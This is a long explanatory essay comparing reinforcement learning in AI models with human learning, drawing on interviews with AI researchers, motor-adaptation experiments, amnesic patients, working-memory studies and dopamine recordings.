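| Building a company | Yes, after years | No |

Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model works through a screen as a person would, to book an event or submit a tax return. Progress had been much slower than in programming, even though computer use seems just as suited to RL because it is usually obvious whether the task was completed. He attributes the slower progress largely to the difficulty of repeating attempts on live websites.

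Companies can build imitations of common websites and applications for models to practise on, though in mid-2026 Patel thought that this still took too much human labour. He expected it to get easier as models became better programmers, and thought that computer use might soon be solved. He therefore presents the slow progress on computer use more as a sign of what RL depends on than as a permanent limit. The example fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because he also mentions other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining and the size of video, an hour of which takes up about a million tokens.

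Patel's more serious cases are starting a business, winning an election and trading in the markets. Nobody can recreate Texas in 1948 for a thousand agents to run for the Senate, and the opponents wouldn't behave the same way twice. A person learning politics gets only a handful of campaigns and has to learn a lot from each. Patel concludes that a system would need to learn from scarce, ambiguous experience, which is where RL on language models is weakest. This problem is separate from the one Karpathy hoped a council of model judges would solve, because even perfect judging wouldn't provide more campaigns to learn from.

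AI companies are betting that they can avoid the problem by having models practise millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings. The models may acquire general habits, such as making a plan, noticing an error and trying something else, that also work where no practice is possible. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether skills will transfer that far. He sees a hint that they may not in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on long inputs if they trained only on shorter ones. This is weak evidence, as Patel partly admits, because it concerns how much text a model can handle, not whether it can apply a strategy in a new field.

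### Test scores and useful work

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models were less impressive at work than in tests, which suggests that their skills do not transfer freely. He described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. He found it hard to reconcile this behaviour with the models' results in difficult tests.

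One of Sutskever's explanations was that companies choose their RL tasks with the tests in mind. He imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thought the models were like the first, only more so. If he is right, the problem is partly how people choose the training tasks, and a wider range might help. But the comparison also suggests that the second student has something that practice alone doesn't supply.

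Ten months later, two researchers who work on RL still took the problem seriously. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Millidge suggested that models might become extremely good at everything people turn into a test or a training task, while a gap between those tasks and reality persists. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice. Schulman agreed that it was a possible obstacle, and said that models have worse judgement than people in some areas and can't check their own work well enough. He added that a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times more productive.

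To test for this gap, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

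The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but on one employer's office tasks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in office work. Results from a single employer's tasks can't separate the effects of RL from those of pretraining or missing background knowledge. Still, the models' failings are mostly in things an answer key doesn't measure, such as deciding which result is worth reporting. The same month's proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't require that decision, because everybody already knew which statement to prove.

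## Experiments on movement and on patients with brain damage

Karpathy accepts that people use RL for simple motor tasks, such as throwing a ball at a hoop, but even this may concede too much. A thrower who sees the ball drop short and to the left knows roughly how to change the next throw, whereas a hit-or-miss reward would be the same for every miss. The difference between how a movement looks or feels and how the learner expected it to look or feel is a *sensory prediction error*, which the learner can correct without any reward.

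A throw gives both signals at once, so watching people practise can't show which one they learn from. Experimenters can separate the two in the laboratory, and some kinds of brain damage separate them too.

### Reaching with a rotated cursor

In the standard experiment, a screen hides the volunteer's hand and a cursor shows where it is. The volunteer moves the cursor through a target in one quick stroke. Then the experimenter rotates the cursor's path, say by 30° anticlockwise, so that a hand moving straight at the target sends the cursor off to the left. Over the next few dozen strokes, volunteers gradually move their hands further to the right until the cursor passes close to the target. Researchers call this *motor adaptation*. When the rotation ends, volunteers at first miss to the right, even if they know it has ended. Researchers call this error the *aftereffect*.

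A simple formula describes the average course of adaptation quite well:

$$x(n+1) = A\,x(n) + B\,e(n).$$

Here $x(n)$ is the correction on stroke $n$, in degrees, and $e(n)$ is the error that remains. $A$ is the share of the correction that survives from one stroke to the next, and $B$ is the share of each error that the learner corrects. With a 30° rotation, $A = 0.98$ and $B = 0.1$, learning goes like this:

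| Stroke | Correction | Remaining error | Correction on the next stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 30° | 3.0° |
| 2 | 3.0° | 27.0° | 5.6° |
| 3 | 5.6° | 24.4° | 8.0° |
| 4 | 8.0° | 22.0° | 10.0° |
| 20 | 22.8° | 7.2° | 23.1° |

The correction settles at 25°, where forgetting removes half a degree per stroke and learning from the remaining 5° of error restores it.

The formula contains no reward, and the learner never has to try anything at random, because each error shows which way to correct the movement. If a person can judge the cursor's direction to the nearest degree within a 60° range, one stroke can provide up to about 6 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit from knowing only whether the stroke hit or missed.

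### How automatic learning spoiled a good strategy

People can also correct for the rotation by thinking. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) used a ring of targets 45° apart and rotated the cursor by 45° anticlockwise. After one group had missed badly on two strokes, the experimenters explained the rotation and told them to aim at the next target clockwise. The cursor immediately landed on the proper target.

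The volunteers then got worse, as the cursor drifted a little further with each movement from the proper target towards the one they were aiming at. This frustrated them, and none of them could explain it.

The drift makes sense if $e(n)$ measures the gap between the cursor and the point of aim, because the volunteers aimed at the neighbouring target and saw the cursor land 45° from it. With the values of $A$ and $B$ used above, an automatic correction would push the cursor 4.5° off the proper target after one stroke and about 8.5° off after two. A learner driven by success would have had no reason to change, because the strategy was working.

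Two further results support this reading. In the early strokes, the volunteers with the strategy adapted about as fast as a second group without one, and the two groups had similar aftereffects (14.4° and 16.5° on average). When the first group later aimed at the neighbouring target without any rotation, they had no aftereffect, so aiming off target can't have caused the earlier one. The study involved only 18 people, but *Sensory prediction errors, not performance errors, update memories in visuomotor adaptation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2018) reports the same drift in four versions of the task, whether the proper target, the neighbouring one, both or neither vanished once the hand started to move.

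*Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011) reports that with longer training, the drift reversed after about 100 strokes and the cursor eventually returned to the target. The volunteers had changed their aim to compensate for their own automatic adaptation.

Automatic learning also depends on success, not only on the size of the sensory error. Kim, Parvin and Ivry (2019), in *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning*, fixed the cursor's error in advance, so that volunteers couldn't alter it, and varied the size of the target. The cursor was always off by the same angle, but it hit the large target and missed the small one. Hitting the target markedly weakened adaptation, which is odd if rewards strengthen whatever came before them. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that automatic and deliberate learning both respond to errors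 in the task, so they compete to correct the same mistake.

### Deliberate aim and automatic correction

Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, measured the two kinds of learning separately. They tested 60 people over 320 strokes with a 45° rotation. They put a ring of numbers around the target and asked half of the volunteers to say, before every stroke, which number they would aim at. Subtracting the stated aim from the actual direction of the hand leaves the automatic part of the learning.

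Deliberate aim changed in large steps at first and then settled. The volunteers were more likely to change it after a miss, though they also changed it after more than a fifth of hits. The automatic part grew slowly and steadily, reaching about 34° in people who saw the cursor throughout the stroke and 26° in people who saw only where it finished. Deliberate aim made up most of the rest. Volunteers who never had to report an aim probably also combined the two, because their aftereffects were also well short of 45° when Taylor and colleagues told them to aim straight at the target.

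The deliberate part looks more like trial and error, but the volunteers could see how far the cursor had missed and on which side, so they were learning from more than a score.

Researchers still disagree about the automatic part of motor learning. Ruttle, ’t Hart and Henriques (2021), in *Implicit motor learning within three trials*, measured it after every movement and found that it was close to its limit after one to three movements, which is hard to reconcile with a slow, steady rise. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that it still levelled off when people practised for five days. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (2022) explains it as a realignment of where people feel their hand to be. None of these findings suggests that reward controls the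 process.

It is also risky to infer the kind of learning from performance alone. In *Training Context Determines Implicit and Explicit Contributions to Motor Adaptation*, two groups compensated for an altered cursor equally fast and fully, but one relied more on strategy and the other more on automatic adaptation.

### Hits and misses alone

Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, tested whether people adapt when reward is their only feedback. They increased a rotation to 8° in steps of 1°, with 40 strokes at each step. One group saw the cursor throughout. Another never saw it and learned only whether they had hit the target, which exploded if they had. Both groups adapted almost completely, by 7.63° and 7.49° respectively.

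People can therefore learn a movement from reward alone, as Karpathy supposed, but the two groups learned different things. Afterwards, the volunteers pointed with their left hand to where their unseen right hand had been. Those who had seen the cursor were off by nearly 9°, so adaptation had changed their sense of where their movements took their hand. The reward group showed no such change. Their learning also carried over less to other directions, and their movements varied more, as one would expect of people searching for something that works.

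A third group saw the cursor only at the end of each stroke. Izawa and Shadmehr fitted a model with both kinds of learning to the results:

| What people saw | Correction learned from sensory error | Correction learned from reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor throughout | 7.8° | 0.3° |
| Cursor at the end only | 4.5° | 3.3° |

Reward hardly mattered unless people had a poor view of the cursor, partly because those who could see it hit the target more than 95% of the time, so the reward seldom gave them new information. The groups were small (seven people each in the first experiment), and the split between the two columns depends on the model being right.

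The small steps probably mattered too. The target was 6° wide, so a 1° step left plenty of hits to learn from. A sudden 30° rotation would have produced a long run of misses and no information about which way to turn, much as a language model learns nothing under GRPO from a problem it always fails.

Learning from reward also seems to last. In *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance between exploration and motor noise*, Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015) trained 60 young adults to correct for a 15° rotation. Some saw the cursor, while others received a reward signal that showed only whether they had hit or missed. The reward group retained the correction better after all feedback stopped.

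#### Thinking about where to aim

This lasting effect may come from conscious strategy. *The relationship between reinforcement and explicit control during visuomotor adaptation* (Codol, Holland and Galea, 2018) reports an experiment in which 80 people first learned to correct for a 20° rotation with the cursor in view. For the next 200 strokes, half of them had to rely mostly on a pleasant sound that marked a hit. The experimenters then removed all feedback. People trained with the sound kept almost the whole correction if they were told to carry on as before. If they were told to stop aiming off target, they kept no more than people who had seen the cursor all along. Both groups still corrected by about 5° without knowing it.

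When the cursor first disappeared, the people who had only the sound slipped back towards their old direction and then recovered. Codol and colleagues doubt that reinforcement could explain the recovery, because people rarely hit the target when they had slipped furthest, and so had few successes to reinforce. More likely, these people noticed that something had gone wrong and worked out what to do.

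A second experiment made it harder for some people to think about their aim. Thirty people learned to correct for a 20° rotation, then had to keep correcting for it when told only whether they had hit or missed. One group knew about the rotation and had about a second to prepare each movement. A second group also knew about it but had to start moving within 130–300 milliseconds of seeing the target, too little time to work out a rotated aim. For a third group, the rotation grew so gradually that they barely noticed it. Only the first group stayed in the rewarded zone. The other groups' corrections fell to roughly 10–15°.

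These results almost reverse Karpathy's division, in which people learn movements from reward and solve problems by thinking. The people who did best when given only a reward were those who could think about the task.

But the evidence is mixed. Volunteers in the studies by Izawa and Shadmehr and by Therrien and colleagues adapted to a gradual rotation using only feedback about whether they hit the target. Codol and colleagues' third group learned with the cursor visible and then had to keep the correction without it, which may be harder than building up a correction from hits. Izawa and Shadmehr did not measure deliberate aiming, so nobody knows how much their volunteers used it. Codol and colleagues also excluded 14 of the 54 people who trained with the sound, because they hit the target less than 40% of the time. The exclusion was reasonable in a study of how well people keep a skill,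 but it means that about a quarter of these healthy young adults could not maintain a 20° correction by reward.

#### What money improves

*Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* (Lehnberg, Paul and colleagues, 2026) suggests another role for reward. In the experiment, 66 people used a joystick to play two games with a 40° rotation. In one game, they could steer the cursor all the way to the target. In the other, they could only launch it, and it then travelled on by itself. Some people won money for accuracy, some lost money for inaccuracy, and some neither won nor lost any.

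Both money groups did better than the unpaid group at steering. At launching, the three groups were about equal, although everyone improved with practice. A launch leaves no time for correction, so people could improve only by planning the next attempt better. RL should help with that planning if reward strengthens successful actions. Instead, money seems to have helped people correct a movement while it was still under way. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect on launching. Everyone could also see the cursor, so the experiment tested whether reward helps people who can already see their errors, not what reward can do alone.

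#### Back to the hoop

Throwing a ball resembles the launching game, and the thrower sees every miss, so much of the fine tuning in Karpathy's example is probably learning from error. Reward more naturally explains how a player chooses between techniques. A player whose underarm throws keep going in has a reason to stay with them, and sensory error would not have led her to try underarm in the first place.

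Laboratory tasks can't show how large that role is. They usually last a few hundred movements, and they ask adults to recalibrate a reach they have practised since infancy rather than learn a new skill. Codol and colleagues think that unconscious reinforcement may need far more practice than they gave participants, or a night's sleep. Years of playing basketball might build habits through reward that wouldn't appear in an hour of moving a cursor.

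### Movement that is mostly inborn

Some skills need little learning. Karpathy told Patel that the newborn zebra's running is "baked in" by evolution, though he had no idea how DNA encodes it. Patel objected that three gigabytes of human DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. He thought evolution supplies a method of learning more than it supplies knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, and said there must be some dramatic compression and some learning algorithms that take over after birth.

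The zebra example is a reason not to assume that an animal learned a skill just because it has one. But it is a poor guide to human skills, because babies take about a year to walk and nobody is born able to shoot a basketball. The zebra's skill was also selected by its outcomes, since foals that couldn't keep up were more likely to die. Evolution produced the skill through an extremely slow kind of trial and error, with roughly one result per life.

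### Cerebellar damage and learning from reward

The cerebellum helps coordinate movement, and people with damage to it are bad at adapting to a rotated cursor. If learning from reward depends on other parts of the brain, these people should still be able to learn that way. Therrien and colleagues tested 12 patients and 12 healthy people of similar age on a 15° rotation, once with the cursor visible and once with feedback only on whether they hit or missed. In the reward version, a movement counted as a hit if it went further in the right direction than the average of the person's last ten, so the difficulty adjusted to each person's progress.

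With the cursor visible, the patients appeared to adapt almost completely, but their hands set off in the old direction and curved towards the target as they watched the cursor. When the cursor disappeared, their reaches immediately returned to nearly the original direction. The patients learned less from reward than the healthy group did, but they kept what they had learned.

Therrien and colleagues explained the smaller gain with a simple model. The direction of a stroke is

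$$y = x + \varepsilon + m,$$

where $x$ is the person's current best guess, $\varepsilon$ is a variation that the person is trying out and $m$ is noise in the movement that the person doesn't know about. After a hit, $x$ changes to $x + \varepsilon$. After a miss, it stays the same.

Suppose the best guess and the recent average are both 5°. The patient aims 3° lower, at 2°, but a jerk of the arm adds 4°. The hand goes to 6°, which counts as a hit, so the best guess moves to 2°, in the wrong direction. The reward has strengthened a choice that did not cause the success, as with the useless detours in Karpathy's mathematics example. By the model's estimate, the patients explored about as much as healthy people of their age, but their movements were much noisier. Their reward rate was 57%, compared with 73% for the healthy people.

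In *Increasing Motor Noise Impairs Reinforcement Learning in Healthy Individuals*, Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2018) added as much noise to healthy people's movements as the patients had in theirs, and the healthy people's learning suffered. But Vassiliadis, Derosiere and Duque (2019), in *Beyond Motor Noise*, point out that the patients still learned considerably worse, which suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. They argue that the cerebellum may contribute directly to learning from reward because it is closely connected to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that scientists usually associate with such learning.

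The patient study is probably the best support for Karpathy's concession, because it shows people learning a movement from reward when learning from error has failed. But it separates two kinds of motor learning rather than movement from thought. The patients might have been thinking about where to aim, like the volunteers Codol and colleagues tested.

### Amnesia and skill

Another kind of brain damage does affect movement and thought differently. In 1953 a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a man known as H.M. by removing part of the temporal lobe on each side of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became much rarer, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events.

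The psychologist Brenda Milner later asked him to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He became faster and more accurate over three days, although he didn't remember having done the task before. In later research he kept the skill for almost a year. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that he could learn new motor skills but learned only very short mazes, and those extremely slowly.

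H.M. practiced feeling his way through a maze by hand. He got faster but did not make fewer wrong turns, so he was learning how to move through a maze without learning the route.

H.M.'s skill at mirror drawing may not have come from reward, because he could see and correct his error whenever his pencil left the line. He could also adapt to prisms that shifted everything he saw to one side, a task similar to the one with the rotated cursor.

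He also kept some ability to learn facts. Five years after the operation he moved to a new house, where he lived until 1974, and he could draw an accurate floor plan of it even three years after leaving. Walking from room to room thousands of times had apparently taught him something he couldn't have learned from being told. This doesn't fit a neat division between learning movements and learning facts, though he needed an enormous amount of repetition.

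#### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle once seemed to challenge the division much more strongly. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five discs need 31. Early reports that amnesic patients could learn the puzzle suggested that people can gradually get better at solving problems, as they can at drawing, without remembering any of the practice. This would have been a problem for Karpathy's view, because if practice simply strengthened good moves, we would expect gradual improvement without conscious memory.

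Later studies cast doubt on the finding. In 2001 Xu and Corkin retested H.M., along with another severely amnesic patient, and neither could learn the puzzle. *The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia* (Winter, Broman and colleagues, 2001) described an amnesic patient, M.S., who learned little over daily sessions. He later solved the puzzle, but he did so by finding a rule that he could apply consciously.

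These cases favour Karpathy's view of problem-solving. People gain little from repeating a problem if they can't remember their earlier attempts, and they hardly need to repeat it once they have found the rule. But the cases concern only three patients, and H.M.'s results are hard to interpret. His epilepsy medicine had shrunk his cerebellum and made him slow, and he usually scored below healthy people on motor tasks even when he improved.

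### Predicting the weather from cards

The clearest evidence of gradual learning beyond movement skills comes from a guessing game. A volunteer sees a few patterned cards, predicts rain or sunshine, and then sees the correct answer. Each combination of cards makes one outcome more likely but never certain, so remembering what happened last time doesn't help much.

In *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) gave this game to amnesic patients and to people with Parkinson's disease. The amnesic patients learned it normally but remembered very little about the session. The people with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but failed to learn the game. Because each group was impaired at a different task, the result can't be explained by learning the game being harder than remembering the session, or the reverse.

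Parkinson's disease reduces the supply of dopamine to the neostriatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia. Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine carries a reward prediction error. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the neostriatum matters for learning associations gradually, in judgements as well as in movements. If they are right, some of what people call thinking is gradually learned habit, which is distinct from conscious memory.

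The result is weaker evidence for RL than it looks. With only two possible answers, being told "wrong" also reveals the right one, so the game can't show whether people learn from rewards or from correct labels. Predicting the weather this way is also more like developing a hunch than grasping a concept.

Later work has questioned whether the weather game measures habits. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price compared people with Parkinson's disease with healthy older and younger adults. Both the patients and the healthy older adults did poorly at the game, and the results suggest that players depend on conscious processes, such as testing hypotheses. Only the patients were impaired on a second task, in which people sort items by a combination of features and which seems to rely more on unconscious learning. These results still support a role for the basal ganglia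 in learning that isn't about movement, but in the second task rather than the weather game.

Healthy people may seldom need their capacity to learn by habit. Monkeys with damage to the hippocampus learn which of two objects hides a reward at a normal rate, but H.M. and another amnesic patient could not learn such choices. In a UC San Diego account of a study of two other amnesic patients, Larry Squire explains that people may have the same capacity for habits as monkeys, but that it is "ordinarily obscured by our excellent capacity to learn by conscious memorization". A student who can remember an answer after one correction has little need for habit learning, which takes hundreds of corrections.

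## Experiments on human choice and recordings of dopamine

Most of psychologists' evidence for RL in people comes from games in which a volunteer repeatedly makes the same few choices for points. In a *bandit* task, named after slot machines, she picks one of several options, sees how many points it gives and picks again. Over many rounds people come to prefer the options that give more points, and a very simple learning rule describes their choices fairly well. The activity of certain brain cells also resembles the rule. But a volunteer who simply remembers which option gave more points will also come to prefer it, and most of these games can't distinguish the two kinds of learning.

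### A running estimate or a remembered answer

The rule keeps one number, $Q$, for each option, which estimates the reward it brings. After every choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves part of the way towards the reward $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q).$$

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, and $\alpha$ is again the learning rate. The error doesn't include future reward here, because the volunteer's choice doesn't affect which options she sees next. The learner usually picks the option with the highest $Q$, but sometimes tries another.

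If $Q$ starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the option gives a reward of 1 every time, the estimate rises to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27. It takes 22 rewards to pass 0.9. A person who holds the answer in *working memory*, the information she can keep in mind and use at once, needs only one reward. But working memory has room for only a few items and soon loses them. The slow estimate is also more useful when rewards are unreliable. If an option gives a reward of 1 on 70% of choices, the estimate settles near 0.7, and one choice without a reward lowers it by only about 0.07.

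Anyone who fits only the slow rule to people's choices can easily mistake memory for fast RL, because perfect recall after one success looks like a learning rate of 1.

Confusing instructions can lead researchers to misjudge how participants make choices. In the two-stage task, a first choice usually leads to one pair of further options and occasionally to another pair, and only the second choice can earn a reward. After a win that came by the unusual route, somebody who just strengthens rewarded actions will repeat the first choice, while somebody who understands the layout will often switch. Earlier experiments had found a mixture of the two patterns in healthy adults. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that, on average, the signs of simple strengthening disappeared when researchers explained the task through a story about physical causes instead of abstract symbols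 and probabilities. The team's simulations showed that people who plan ahead with a wrong idea of the task can look as if they partly rely on RL.

### Varying how much people must remember

Working memory has a limited capacity and the $Q$ rule doesn't, so an experimenter can separate their effects by varying how much a person has to learn at once. Collins and Frank (2012) did this in *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?* A volunteer sees a picture, presses one of three keys and finds out whether she was right. The right key for a picture never changes. Some blocks have only two pictures and others have up to six, but each picture appears about as often in a large block as in a small one.

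The $Q$ rule treats every picture separately, so it should learn a picture's key in the same number of appearances whether there is one other picture in the block or five. People don't behave like that. With two pictures they are almost perfect straight away, and with six they improve gradually. Collins and Frank concluded that working memory does much of what researchers had credited to RL in such tasks, and that a slower process, which they took to be RL, helps out when memory is full. The model that grew out of this work mixes the two:

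$$P(\text{key}) = w\,P_{\text{memory}}(\text{key}) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{RL}}(\text{key}), \qquad w = \rho\,\min(1, C/n).$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures, $C$ is how many the person can hold in mind, and $\rho$ is her general reliance on memory. A person with $C = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$ gives memory a weight of 0.9 when there are two or three pictures, but 0.45 when there are six.

Collins and Frank also compared people with different versions of two genes. Variation in a gene linked to the prefrontal cortex correlated with the model's estimate of memory capacity, and variation in a gene linked to the basal ganglia correlated with the RL learning rate. This fits the idea of two separate systems, but links between single genes and behaviour in samples of this size (79 people) have often failed to replicate.

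People with schizophrenia do badly at many reward-learning tasks. According to *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age*, a study with the picture task found that working memory accounted for the whole deficit, which might otherwise look like a fault in RL.

### People repeat their mistakes

For more than a decade, researchers who used this task assumed that the slow process was RL. Anne Collins, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested that assumption in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025) by reanalysing seven data sets from 594 people, including children, people with schizophrenia and older adults. The feedback was always truthful in six of the sets, but in the seventh, with 34 people, the right key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time.

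Her main evidence comes from wrong answers. Each picture has one correct key and two wrong ones. Suppose the middle key is correct for the cow, and a volunteer has already pressed the left key twice and been told it was wrong. If the volunteer learns by reinforcement, another mistake on the cow should more likely be the right-hand key than the left, because two bad results have lowered the left key's estimated value.

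In blocks with few pictures, people avoided their earlier mistakes. In blocks with six pictures, this effect vanished in four of the five data sets that had blocks of that size. Late in learning, it reversed in two data sets, so that people mostly made the mistake they had made more often before. Random carelessness can't explain this, because enough of it to hide the effect would also have made people far less accurate than they were.

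Collins first tried to fit people's choices with RL by changing how it handles failure. In one version, the slow process learned only from right answers, much like a policy gradient that gives failures a reward of 0 and doesn't subtract the average reward. Even this version avoided past mistakes better than people did. Working memory learns from errors and still contributes a little when there are six pictures, so the slow process had to be counteracting its tendency to avoid past mistakes.

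The model that fit best in all six sets with truthful feedback has a slow process that treats a wrong answer as if it were right. Whatever the result, the strength $H$ of the link between the picture and the chosen key changes by

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(1 - H),$$

though $\alpha$ may be smaller after an error. If a link starts at 0.33 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a wrong answer lowers an RL estimate to 0.30 but raises the habit to 0.40. Collins calls this process habit-like. It is a kind of imitation learning in which people copy themselves. The set with unreliable feedback gave the same result, which matters because a slow average of rewards would have been most useful there.

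#### How habit and memory can imitate RL

A habit like this is useless alone. If a volunteer guesses at random, she strengthens the right and wrong keys equally and stays at chance. But suppose that working memory helps her to press the right key eight times and a wrong one twice. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.1$ throughout, the two processes end up as follows:

| | Strength of the right key | Strength of the wrong key |
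|---|---|---|
| RL estimate | 0.57 | 0 |
| Habit | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Working memory and habit now both favour the right key, and habit will keep favouring it after working memory has lost the answer. Collins simulated a game with two options and found that when working memory guided even half of the choices, habit learned preferences much like those of RL. Such a game has only one wrong option, so a researcher can't use it to check whether people avoid the mistakes they have made most. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5*, a summary of a talk by Collins, says that the two systems together behave like RL without computing values.

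Collins has good evidence against the slow $Q$ rule in this task, but not against RL in the broad sense, since memory and habit together increase a person's reward over time. Reward has a different role here than in the $Q$ rule, because the volunteer uses it to find out which key is right and then remembers the answer for a while. Seeing "correct" is therefore more like getting information than getting a prize. In one of the data sets, people tried to gain points in half the blocks and to avoid losing them in the other half, and they learned the same way in both.

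The task also limits what we can conclude about intellectual learning, because learning that the cow goes with the middle key involves no concept that could help with the next picture. If people avoid standard RL even here, where it would be easy to use, it seems less likely to be the main way they learn algebra, though this extrapolates from a few minutes of pressing keys.

### Letting a neural network find the rule

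Collins had to write down each model before she could test it, so a version of RL that she didn't think of might have done better. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, reduced this problem by letting neural networks find parts of the model from the data. They had 862 people play a bandit game with four options. Each option paid between 1 and 100 points, and the payments drifted over 150 rounds. This gave them about 618,000 choices. They fitted every model to most of the players and then tested how often it predicted the choices of others:

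| Model | What it can use | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard RL | A $Q$ rule with forgetting, plus a tendency to repeat or switch | 60.6% |
| RL with a learned formula | The same information, combined in any way | 60.8% |
| RL with context | Also the estimates for the other options | 65.4% |
| RL with memory | A rich record of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Everything, with no built-in structure | 68.3% |

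Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The learned formula barely helped, and when Eckstein and colleagues inspected it, it was more or less the standard one. So the standard formula is about as good as any that uses only the old estimate and the latest reward, and people must be using more than those two quantities.

One reason is that people were more likely to stay with an option whose payments had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. The $Q$ rule can favor an option whose payments are falling. Suppose that one option paid 40 points and then 60, while another paid 80 and then 60. With estimates that start at 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the rule ends at 52.5 for the first option and 62.5 for the second, so it gives a higher value to the one that is getting worse. People also stuck with one option for about seven rounds on average, compared with 4.5 for the learned-formula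 version of RL, and occasionally tried all four in turn, apparently to check whether conditions had changed.

The successful memory model turns each reward directly into a value, without comparing the reward with the option's old value, so it contains no reward prediction error of the usual kind. Its memory determines how strongly it responds to a reward, and part of that memory rises slowly after large rewards and falls after small ones. The model therefore still includes gradual averaging, but the average changes how people respond to a reward and is not the score used to choose between options.

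Standard RL still achieves about four-fifths of the best prediction's improvement over guessing, which helps explain why psychologists found it so convincing. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to all the players, and a flexible network can pick up differences between players as well as changes in a single player. Their extra checks suggest that this doesn't explain the main result, but they say it may contribute.

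### Dopamine and surprise

The best evidence for RL in the brain comes from recordings of neurons that release dopamine. Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported in 1997 that many of these cells in macaques behaved almost exactly like $\delta$, the reward prediction error in temporal-difference learning. If a reward is worth 1 and there is no discount for delay, the comparison looks like this:

| Event | $\delta$ | Dopamine neurons |
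|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives unexpectedly | +1 | Fire more |
| A cue appears that predicts a reward | +1 | Fire more |
| The predicted reward arrives | 0 | No change |
| The predicted reward fails to arrive | −1 | Fire less |

The cells responded to how much better or worse things were than expected, not simply to reward. Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed the algorithm in the 1980s without these recordings, so the match was a striking success for the theory. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments responded this way. Researchers have since found similar signals in other species and tasks, and with other measurement methods.

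Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it. They relied on an effect called *blocking*. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and a light then comes on with the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the sugar is no surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe how Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons in this situation. The rats then learned about the new cue, as if the reward had been surprising. When other researchers suppressed the neurons, the effect was like that of a disappointing reward.

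The brain may predict rewards in more detail than the basic algorithm needs. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025) describes work by the neuroscientist Adam Lowet and his colleagues on the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives much of the brain's dopamine. They found evidence for a circuit that represents the range of possible rewards, not just their average. Such a circuit could distinguish a guaranteed 50 points from a coin toss for 100. A similar method in machine learning is called distributional RL.

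### Looking back for causes

A signal can match the reward prediction error in many experiments and still be something else. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a reward to its cause. Instead of learning how often a reward follows a tone, for example, an animal would learn whether the tone comes before rewards more often than it would by chance. A tone that preceded nine out of ten rewards but only one in ten other moments would be a good candidate for a cause.

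The two theories predict the same dopamine signals in most of the classic experiments. Jeong and colleagues therefore devised eleven tests in mice where the predictions differ. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew in every animal, whereas a prediction error should start high and fall slightly, because the first drops are the most surprising. In another test, mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after a sound, and then the researchers lengthened the wait to 9 seconds. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the sound hardly changed. A prediction error should have shrunk, because a longer delay should make the sound less valuable.

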